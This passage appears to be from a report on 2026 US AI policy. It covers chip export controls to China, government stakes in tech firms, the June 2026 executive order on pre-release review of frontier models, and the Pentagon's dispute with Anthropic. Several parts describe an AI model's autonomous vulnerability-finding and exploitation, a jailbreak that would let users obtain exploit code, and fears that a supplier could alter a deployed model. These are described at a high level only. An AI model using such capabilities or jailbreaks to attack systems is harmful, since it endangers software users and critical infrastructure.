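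On December 8, 2025, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200 chip, which has roughly six times the H20's processing power, in return for 25% of the revenue. In January, the Commerce Department, which had generally refused such sales, began reviewing them case by case. It required independent testing of the chips in the United States and capped each company's sales to China at half its sales to American customers.

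The government found a more legally cautious way to collect its 25%. The chips are made in Taiwan and now had to pass through the United States for testing, so Trump put a 25% tariff on them as they entered the country. The Constitution allows taxes on imports but not on exports, and a court could still decide that a tariff on chips bound for China was in effect an export tax.

### Overseas data centers and the 2026 defense bill

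Chinese companies could also use advanced chips without importing them, by renting computing power from data centers in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. In June 2026, Commerce issued guidance that exports to Chinese companies' operations outside China needed a license, Transformer reported. The guidance did not settle how the rules applied when a Chinese company rented chips owned by a foreign firm.

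Megaspeed, a Singapore company, bought Nvidia chips.

Commerce released a new rule on November 16 that took effect on November 19. Companies now need a license for advanced AI chips used in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) described the rule as the first policy response to the scandal. By the time the rule came out, Commerce had also used its export powers on AI models.

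Congress was meanwhile considering stronger limits in the defense bill for 2027. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, lists the terms of three measures:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. It would also restrict Chinese companies' remote use of such chips and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips.
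- The Chip Security Act would direct Commerce to require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced AI chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from companies such as ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Allies would have 150 days to adopt similar controls.

Mills (2026) reports in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* that the two companies lobbied the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions. Opponents of the three measures won some concessions. According to a news report posted by Senator Banks's office (2026), negotiators cut the Blackwell ban from two years to 18 months and later let companies service restricted machines with American permission instead of banning such servicing outright.

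On December 3 Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding all three measures to the defense bill. The sponsors needed no further approvals, but Congress had not yet voted on the final text. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Darrell West of the Brookings Institution said Trump would have to sign a defense bill because he wants money for the military and the Iran war. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, gave at least a couple of the measures up to a 65% chance of passing.

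| Date | Decision | Who prevailed |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Commerce requires a license for the H20 | Supporters of tighter controls |
| July and August 2025 | Commerce grants licenses; companies agree to pay 15% | Nvidia |
| December 2025 | Congress drops the GAIN AI Act | Nvidia |
| December 2025 and January 2026 | Trump allows H200 sales, with a 25% charge and a cap | Mostly Nvidia |
| November 2026 | Commerce restricts chips in overseas data centers that serve Chinese companies | Supporters of tighter controls |
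| December 2026 | Leaders agree to put three chip measures in the defense bill | Supporters of tighter controls, if Congress passes it |

### The arguments over selling chips to China

Nvidia argues that China will develop AI with or without its chips. If Chinese developers cannot buy American chips, it says, they will buy from the Chinese company Huawei, giving Huawei more money to improve its own. Nvidia also argues that selling them somewhat older chips keeps them using its software and pays for research in the United States. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave much the same reason for allowing H20 sales. Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, warned in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that the new measures would harm the American chip industry.

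Supporters of tighter controls reply that Chinese developers lack advanced chips more than anything else, and that the Chinese military could benefit from the AI those developers build. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, accused Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang of raising profits "by putting America's national security at risk" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

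Some evidence suggests that export controls slow Chinese companies down. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the bans on shipping advanced chips to China and had never been money. The bans did not keep DeepSeek from building a strong model, R1, which it released the following January.

Nvidia argues that selling chips to China would make the country dependent on the company. This argument is less convincing because Chinese officials discouraged H20 purchases even when Washington allowed them, and China kept trying to replace the chips. But the officials' caution also suggests that they see dependence on Nvidia as a real weakness.

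Smuggling weakens the case for relying on companies to police their customers, but it also means that a stricter ban would not work without better enforcement. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told senators on December 3 that he now believes people are smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China. He said the supply chain is complicated because Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which assemble and sell the finished machines, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026). He denied that Nvidia had knowingly sold to any company that diverted chips. Three days before the hearing, Nvidia said it would require overseas firms that rent out its chips to install software that can track the chips.

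By then Nvidia had less to lose from a ban. Faisal reports that the company had stopped selling licensed H200s and had told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it still made $2.4 billion there in the latest quarter from less advanced chips. At the hearing Senator Jim Banks, who sponsored the GAIN AI Act, said Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting it and accused Huang of changing his position. Nvidia reported spending roughly that much on all its federal lobbying in 2025, so Banks's figure probably includes work on other subjects.

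### Government stakes in Intel and AI companies

The administration has also bought shares in technology companies. In August 2025 it took about 10% of Intel, the struggling American chipmaker, for $8.9 billion. Most of the money came from grants that the Biden administration had awarded Intel to build factories but had not yet paid. Two weeks earlier, Trump had demanded the resignation of Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, but he dropped the demand after they met.

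Intel received its money with fewer conditions, and taxpayers received shares that could rise in value. The government took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. Critics objected that the government had changed the terms of a grant after awarding it, and that a partly government-owned company might get favors its competitors did not.

In June 2026 officials reportedly also discussed taking stakes in AI companies. Nobody had settled the details of a possible OpenAI deal, according to *The Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake* (Chen, 2026). A month later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government a 5% stake. Altman suggested that other leading AI companies do the same, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026).

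Altman argues that public ownership is the best way to share the gains from AI, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). He also had other reasons to make an offer. The newspaper noted rising political pressure on the company, and Sanders had just proposed a one-time tax that would take 50% of major AI companies' stock for a public fund. A voluntary gift of 5% would cost shareholders far less and might win the government's goodwill.

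### What data centers have added to the economy

The administration often cites economic growth to justify its support for AI companies. That growth is hard to measure because data centers contain many imported parts. If a company spends $1 billion on chips from Taiwan, investment rises by $1 billion, but so do imports, which economists subtract when they calculate gross domestic product. The purchase therefore adds nothing to American output, although constructing and wiring the building adds to it.

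Even so, Rugaber and colleagues reported in September 2026 that investment in data centers and their equipment had sped up economic growth and lifted the stock market, which made higher-income Americans richer and led them to spend more. Because of the imports, the gain to American output is smaller than the sums companies announce at the White House. Any larger benefits would have to come later, from how businesses use AI, and a safety rule for a few developers would not necessarily reduce them.

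The link to the stock market still gives politicians a reason to be careful about regulating AI. If a new rule, even a good one, caused AI shares to fall sharply, households would lose savings and might spend less.

### Can the government regulate an industry whose revenue it shares?

Governments already profit from companies they regulate. The United States taxes corporate profits at 21%, which gives it a larger claim on most companies' earnings than a 5% shareholding would. The Food and Drug Administration gets almost half of its budget from industry fees and still rejects drugs. The sums from chip sales have also been tiny compared with the federal budget. The Commerce Department tightened its rules in November 2026 even though the government would lose its share of any sales it prevented.

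The chip payments differ from those examples because they depend on a particular decision. A drug company owes its application fee whether or not the agency approves the drug, while Nvidia owed the government 15% only if Commerce allowed the sale. If the H20 endangered national security, a payment did not make it safer, and if the chip was harmless, Commerce had no security reason to demand a payment. This objection would apply even if the money never changed an official's mind, because nobody outside the department could be sure that it hadn't.

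Shares in AI companies would create a weaker but broader conflict of interest. Delaying a model or imposing a fine could reduce the value of the government's own investment. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) also raises this problem. Taking 5% of every leading company would give officials less reason to favor one over another, but they would still have a reason to want the whole industry to do well. Holding the shares in an independent fund would help, as long as neither regulators nor the president could direct it. Some officials may also have a more personal interest, since Transformer reported that ten of them might hold up to $43.8 million of stock in SpaceX or xAI.

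Trump has taken an interest in who runs Nvidia, although the government has no stake in the company. According to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026), Huang told senators that the president called him twice while Huang was out of his job, and that Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about his return. During the hearing, Trump posted that the investigation should be "strong, tough, and concise", and that Huang should be free to continue his work if it found nothing important. The committee plans to question Lutnick on December 17 about the department's chip decisions, and has authorized a subpoena in case he does not come.

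## April to June 2026: the executive order on reviewing new models

For more than a year, the second Trump administration left the testing of new AI models to CAISI and developers that chose to cooperate. It reconsidered in April 2026, after Anthropic built a model so good at hacking that the company would not release it to the public. On June 2, Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to give the government up to 30 days with such models before sharing them more widely. He had called off signing a nearly identical order twelve days earlier, after his former AI adviser David Sacks lobbied him not to sign it.

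### Claude Mythos and the reaction in Washington

Anthropic announced the model, Claude Mythos Preview, on April 7. Its skill at writing code made it very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, though the company had not built it specifically for hacking. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within a few weeks Mythos had found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

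One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. Mythos also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to go from an ordinary user account to complete control of a machine. Developers had fixed all of these flaws by the time Anthropic described them.

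Anthropic made the model available to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software. It hoped they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. By June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and checking and fixing them had become the slow part of the work. The company expected many other developers to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

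On the day of the April announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest banks to the Treasury at short notice, including the chief executives of Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Bessent and Powell wanted banks to prepare for attacks using Mythos or similar models. Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence as a sign that the worry was about the whole financial system and was unrelated to the administration's legal fight with Anthropic over a Pentagon contract.

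Three days later Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said on Fox News that Anthropic had agreed to hold Mythos back "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic had presented the decision as its own and said it needed better safeguards first. Both accounts may be true, since the company had been discussing the model with officials.

The White House then began to influence who could use Mythos. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) cites press reports that the White House stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access, on national security grounds. Dean Ball, the main staff drafter of the AI Action Plan, has called such case-by-case arrangements "opaque and essentially lawless". So even someone who disliked regulation could want written rules. The question became more urgent when tests by OpenAI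 and Britain's AI Security Institute found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 almost as capable as Mythos.

### CAISI's agreements and the idea of licensing

On May 5 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic from August 2024, and had renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported.

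NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often gave CAISI versions with reduced safeguards or none, so testers could see what a model could do if someone got around its protections. Specialists from other agencies could take part, and the agreements allowed testing in classified settings.

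Within a week the Commerce Department had removed the announcement from its website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). Agencies were arguing over who should test AI models. Commerce wanted CAISI to keep the lead, while intelligence agencies wanted to do the job themselves. CAISI had experience with the companies, but Kahn notes that its staff did not necessarily have the intelligence agencies' secret information or hacking expertise.

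In May, Hassett suggested a much stricter system modeled on the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve a new medicine before a company can sell it. An equivalent for AI would probably have needed a new statute. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, rebuked Hassett on social media, writing that Trump was not "in the business of picking winners and losers".

Anonymous White House sources described three camps to Politico, according to the privacy association IAPP. Sacks wanted as little government involvement as possible. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted tighter restrictions on models like Mythos because foreign adversaries might use them as weapons. Wiles and Bessent wanted companies to give the government a voluntary first look.

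Some of Trump's own supporters wanted mandatory oversight. His former adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives signed a letter urging him to have powerful models tested and approved before release. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI's dangers, 87% of Republican voters said the government should be able to block models that threaten national security. Polls by advocacy groups call for some caution, but the margin here is large.

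### The canceled signing on May 21

SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the White House sent companies a draft order late on May 19. The next day, the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony on the afternoon of May 21. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) says the White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already in the air.

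Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Press accounts agree that Sacks lobbied him beforehand, but they rely on anonymous sources and differ on much else:

- Politico reported that Sacks raised the industry's concerns with Trump on Wednesday night, according to Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. Frazier and Rozenshtein put his call on Thursday morning and quote an official who said it was "unbeknownst to anybody".
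- Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Semafor credited both men, along with Sacks, with persuading the White House, helped by allies in the National Economic Council and the vice president's office. Musk replied on X that he had spoken with Trump only after the decision and did not know what was in the order.
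- Some reports blamed the guest list, because several chief executives could not come and planned to send deputies.
- One of Axios's sources said Trump "just hates regulation" and called the order something "doomers" wanted, a mocking word for people who fear an AI catastrophe.

If Musk is right, his call could not have caused the postponement, but it might have helped keep the order on hold. The evidence about Sacks is stronger. He was no longer AI czar but attended briefings on the order that week, where he reportedly said he would not oppose it.

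Sacks told Trump that companies were already cooperating with the government, that a federal review could slow them down and help China, and that a voluntary system might become compulsory. The first point was largely true, but the companies' cooperation also suggests that they could share models without falling behind. The second was stronger, because 90 days is a long time in this industry. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology think tank, noted that developers had recently released six models in about three months. At that rate, officials would have been examining about six models at once under a 90-day review, or about two under a 30-day review.

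The third point is hard to dismiss, since governments sometimes turn voluntary programs into mandatory ones. However, the draft expressly ruled out using its provisions to create a licensing system, and a later government that wanted one would need legal authority with or without this order. Frazier and Rozenshtein accepted that the review had real drawbacks but thought it was still worthwhile. They argued that without an orderly process, the government would probably overreact to the first serious AI cyberattack.

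The industry was divided over the order. Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated that they favored it. Both already shared models with CAISI, and a written procedure might have been better for Anthropic than the informal limits it faced.

### How the order came back

Wiles, Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, revived the order within days, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. Executives at several of the largest AI companies helped by telling officials that models would keep getting more powerful and that the White House could not put off a decision forever. After a meeting on June 1, which Sacks joined remotely, Trump decided that enough companies would accept a 30-day review. He signed the order the next day without a ceremony.

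The terms of the May draft are known only from leaks and press reports, and some early descriptions were inaccurate. SiliconANGLE relayed a report that the draft asked for models "at least" 90 days before release, but the text Gizmodo published says "up to" 90 days. WIRED wrote that the draft would have required companies to give access, but the leaked text made it voluntary. The Washington Post also obtained a draft and found the signed order largely the same, according to GigaLaw's *Trump Signs Executive Order Giving Government Preview of AI Models*.

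| | May draft, from the leaked text | Order signed on June 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Government access before a model goes to other trusted partners | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Can a developer refuse? | Yes | Yes |
| Who decides which models qualify | The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials | The same |
| Commerce's part in designing the review | Other agencies consult the director of NIST, which houses CAISI | They consult the commerce secretary, through the director of NIST |
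| What the text excludes | Any reading of the section as authority for mandatory licensing | The same |

*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, found that the only notable changes were to the length of the review and the role of the commerce secretary. Some companies had asked for a review of just 14 days.

*Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said that Sacks had secured the shorter review and kept the system voluntary. A source also said that he and Ryan Baasch, the deputy director of the National Economic Council, had pushed for the ban on licensing. The leaked draft already included the voluntary system and the ban, so Sacks cannot have won either after May 21, though he may have won them in earlier negotiations. The cut in the review period from 90 days to 30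 is the only substantial change that followed his call.

Sacks called that change a "game changer" because companies could now comply without delaying their releases, according to MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026). Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and former counsel to Vice President Vance, called it a "minor win" and thought Sacks had "lost the war" because Trump had signed nearly the same document anyway.

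This is stronger evidence of influence than exists for most lobbying. The text was ready and the guests were on their way when Sacks spoke to Trump, and the revised order changed the term that companies had complained about most. But Trump already disliked regulation, and other companies successfully lobbied to bring the order back.

### What the June 2026 order does

The full text appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Its main provisions on AI developers are in Section 3, which gave agencies 60 days, until August 1, to design a review with these steps:

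1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the NSA decides, based on a classified test of the model's hacking abilities.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days, with protections for trade secrets and security.
4. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners", who get the model early so that they can find and fix flaws in critical systems.

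The 30 days end when the partners get access to the model, although many news reports described them as a period before public release. The order does not limit how long the partners may have the model before the public gets it. The law firm Fenwick points out in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that the practical delay can be longer than 30 days. Sacks's claim that companies would lose no time holds only if the government's review overlaps with testing they would do anyway and the partner stage is short.

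The new test measures a model's hacking ability directly, whereas Biden's order used computing power as a stand-in for danger. The new approach should be more accurate, since a model's size is not a reliable guide to how dangerous it is. But the new threshold is secret, while Biden's was public. The order lets officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may not know in advance whether its model will qualify.

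The new test also covers only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside the order. Biden's reporting requirement had covered both dangers.

Sacks described a further limit that is not in the order's text. According to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight*, he said officials had agreed to apply the order only to models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", such as Mythos, and not to small updates of existing models. That would reduce the number of reviews, but several small updates could add up to a large change without triggering one. The order itself leaves the threshold to the NSA director.

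Under the clause against licensing, nothing in Section 3 shall "authorize the creation of a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This prevents agencies from using Section 3 as a legal basis for compulsory approval, but does not limit their other powers. Commerce, for example, used its export powers on AI models ten days after the signing. Congress could also pass a licensing law, and a president could revoke the clause.

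Section 2, on cyber defense, contains the order's firmest instructions, all addressed to federal agencies. The Pentagon and the committee that oversees national security systems had 30 days to make cyber defense a priority. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, had the same deadline to issue binding directives for civilian agencies. It also had to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Other clauses directed officials to look for grant money for AI tools that detect flaws and to hire more cybersecurity specialists. Section 4 directed the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

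Section 2 also created an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, which companies can choose to join. It is supposed to coordinate searches for software flaws, confirm that reported flaws are real, and decide which ones need fixing first. This addresses the problem Anthropic's partners had run into, that a model can report flaws faster than people can check and repair them.

The order put the Treasury in charge of forming the clearinghouse, which puzzled many specialists because most of the government's cyber expertise is elsewhere. Frazier and Rozenshtein suggest that the choice reflects Bessent's large role in the response to Mythos. The Treasury also has a reason to be involved because banks are among the most attractive targets for hackers.

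### Reactions to the order

*Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each called the order an important step. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, added that democratic institutions should continue to develop safety rules with advice from technical experts. Participation in the system was voluntary, so the companies had little to lose by praising it.

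The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as the opposite of Biden's approach, contrasting his "top-down" regulation with Trump's partnership with industry. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, welcomed the order but said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled". The two orders overlap less than Warner implied. Biden's required companies to report the results of their own tests, while Trump's created a voluntary process for officials to examine the models themselves.

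Those who wanted more oversight doubted that the order would change much. Aalok Mehta and Lauryn Williams of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, noted that most leading developers already let CAISI test their models before release. In *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, they argued that the order mainly extended this practice to more agencies, and that its delay showed how much sway technology executives had over the White House. They also warned that ignoring public distrust of AI could slow its adoption and hurt the industry the administration was trying to help.

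The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) considered the order more significant, calling it the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before release. That overlooks CAISI's 40 evaluations, but the NSA's power to decide which models qualify was new. Another firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), asked whether officials might use the review to impose "soft mandates" or extract concessions. A company that sells to the government, or needs export licenses from it, may find it hard to refuse a formally voluntary request.

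Juan Londoño, who had supported the administration's electricity pledge in March and was now at the Cato Institute, called the order "a step in the right direction". But he worried that officials could "weaponize" it against companies they were fighting, such as Anthropic. The NSA director would decide which models qualified using a secret standard, and the government would help choose who got early access. An official could use either power to delay a disfavored company's product or keep it from important customers, and outsiders would struggle to prove it.

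The administration's treatment of Mythos gave Londoño's concern some support. Kahn reported in May that officials had examined the expansion of OpenAI's program for GPT-5.5 less closely than Anthropic's, although the two models had similar abilities. But the restrictions on Anthropic were already easing. On the day Trump signed the order, the company announced that it was extending Mythos access to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, after working for several weeks with partners including the US government.

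## February to July 2026: federal action against individual AI companies

The Trump administration used compulsory powers against Anthropic twice between March and June 2026, although the review that Trump ordered in June was voluntary. In March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company would not let the military use its models for every lawful purpose. In June the Commerce Department used export law to cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's newest models, and the company shut the models off for everyone. Officials then persuaded OpenAI to release its new model only to a small group of customers. By the end of June, some executives who had backed deregulation were asking for formal rules.

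### The Pentagon's contract with Anthropic

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Military customers had looser terms than the public, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). They could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude or enforce them technically.

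In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing a new deployment of Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. Officials wanted the company to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all except the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in all its AI contracts.

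In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (the administration's name for the Defense Department), Amodei (2026) explained why the company refused. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A promise to obey the law would therefore not prevent the surveillance he feared. He also thought current AI was too unreliable to choose and attack targets without a human, but he said autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defense and offered to help the Pentagon make the technology more reliable.

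The Pentagon answered that elected officials, not a supplier, should decide which lawful operations the military carries out. Someone also has to judge whether a particular use breaks a contract's limits. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said in court papers that Anthropic's leaders had expected officials to call the company in real time to request an exception. A commander could reasonably object to that. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argued that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses of an essential product.

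### The threats and the supply chain label

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept his terms. He said that if it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and keep it from working with the Pentagon, its partners or any other agency. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei replied that the threats contradicted each other, because one implied that Claude was a danger and the other that it was essential to national security.

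Anthropic refused on February 26. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the supply chain label and wrote that no company doing business with the military could have "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, that would have stopped a defense contractor from using Claude even to write advertisements.

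Hegseth had no such power, as Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* pointed out the same day. The formal letter Anthropic received on March 4 applied only to the use of Claude in work for the Pentagon, according to *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026).

A supply chain risk label lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive computer systems and stop contractors from using its products there. Congress created one version of this power in 2010 because it feared that the global technology industry could be used to attack military networks. Anthropic was the first American company to receive the label from the Pentagon, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). Hegseth invoked two laws, the 2010 provision and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, so Anthropic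 had two designations to challenge.

Michael set out the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memo. He described Claude as a "black box" that Anthropic could disable or alter during a military operation. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. News reports in the court record linked this complaint to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told officials the company did not object to that use.

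Civilian agencies obeyed Trump's post within days. The Treasury and the State Department dropped Anthropic's products, and the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access to them. Yet on March 4, the day Anthropic received its letter, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two courts and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9, because Congress requires challenges under the 2018 law to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. The company presented evidence that customers might cancel contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. In late March, Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the designation under the 2010 law. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to pause the designation under the 2018 law, saying it would not lightly override the Pentagon's judgment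 during a war. The two courts also differed in their final rulings.

| | District court in California, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | The 2010 provision | The 2018 act |
| What counts as a risk | An "adversary" might sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | "Any person" might manipulate a product so that it stops working |
| Could Anthropic disrupt Claude? | No, because it cannot reach a model once the military has installed it | Yes, because it shapes how each new version behaves |
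| Did the Pentagon punish Anthropic for its views? | Yes | No, it acted because the company refused a contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No | Yes, and any mistake over notice did no harm |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, by two votes to one |

Lin, of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, noted that the Pentagon tests each new model before using it. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its case depended on distrust of Anthropic. She found that this distrust came largely from the company's public criticism. She also thought officials had not acted as if they feared sabotage, since they had threatened to compel Anthropic's services, kept negotiating, and later discussed working with the company on Mythos. She wrote that the Pentagon could choose another supplier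 but could not use national security as "a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics".

Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the D.C. Circuit majority, held that the 2018 law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", and he did not question the company's good intentions. He reasoned that the military would eventually need newer versions of Claude, and Anthropic would decide how those behaved. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Because the law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", she took "manipulate" to mean deliberate, deceptive interference. She considered an open refusal to accept a contract term different, and said that under the majority's reading the next supplier would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

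The courts' different conclusions about sabotage are compatible because the two laws define the risk differently, but their conclusions about free speech contradict each other. The majority's explanation fits the order of events, since Hegseth had said in advance what would happen if Anthropic refused the clause. It is harder to reconcile with Michael's memorandum, which also cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason for the designation.

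The majority's reading could also cover many other companies, since most software suppliers change their products through updates. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, said in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision increased uncertainty for contractors.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thought the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The request was still pending in late November, and the designation under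 the 2018 law remained in force.

The administration has treated Anthropic inconsistently outside court. News reports in April said the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Mythos. In early September Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Axios that "we trust Anthropic". The next day Michael wrote that the company was still a supply chain risk, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*.

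### The memorandum on AI in national security

On June 6, 2026, four days after the order on reviewing new models, the White House issued a national security memorandum on the government's own use of AI. It told military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and remove unnecessary obstacles. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, connected several of its terms to the Anthropic dispute:

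- Agencies must use "rigorous security and functionality measures", including testing and verification, to make sure AI systems are reliable, secure and available when needed.
- Agencies may not use AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" against US citizens.
- The government may end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly act against the administration's policy.

The testing duty is firmer than anything in the June 2026 order because agencies must carry it out. It affects developers only indirectly, since a company that wants to sell to these agencies will have to let them test its product.

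The surveillance clause does not resolve Amodei's main concern. It bans unlawful surveillance, but he was worried about surveillance that current law allows, such as combining records the government has bought. The contract clause gives officials a milder option in future disputes of this kind, because they could end a contract without declaring the supplier a security risk.

### The export directive of June 12

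Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 was open to the public and had safeguards against misuse. Anthropic removed some of those safeguards from Mythos 5, which only a limited group of customers could use.

Three days later Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter requiring a license before any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, could use either model. Officials were worried about a "jailbreak", a way of getting around a model's safeguards, that would let ordinary Fable 5 users find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic called the problem narrow, said other companies' models had similar weaknesses, and said officials had not given it detailed written evidence.

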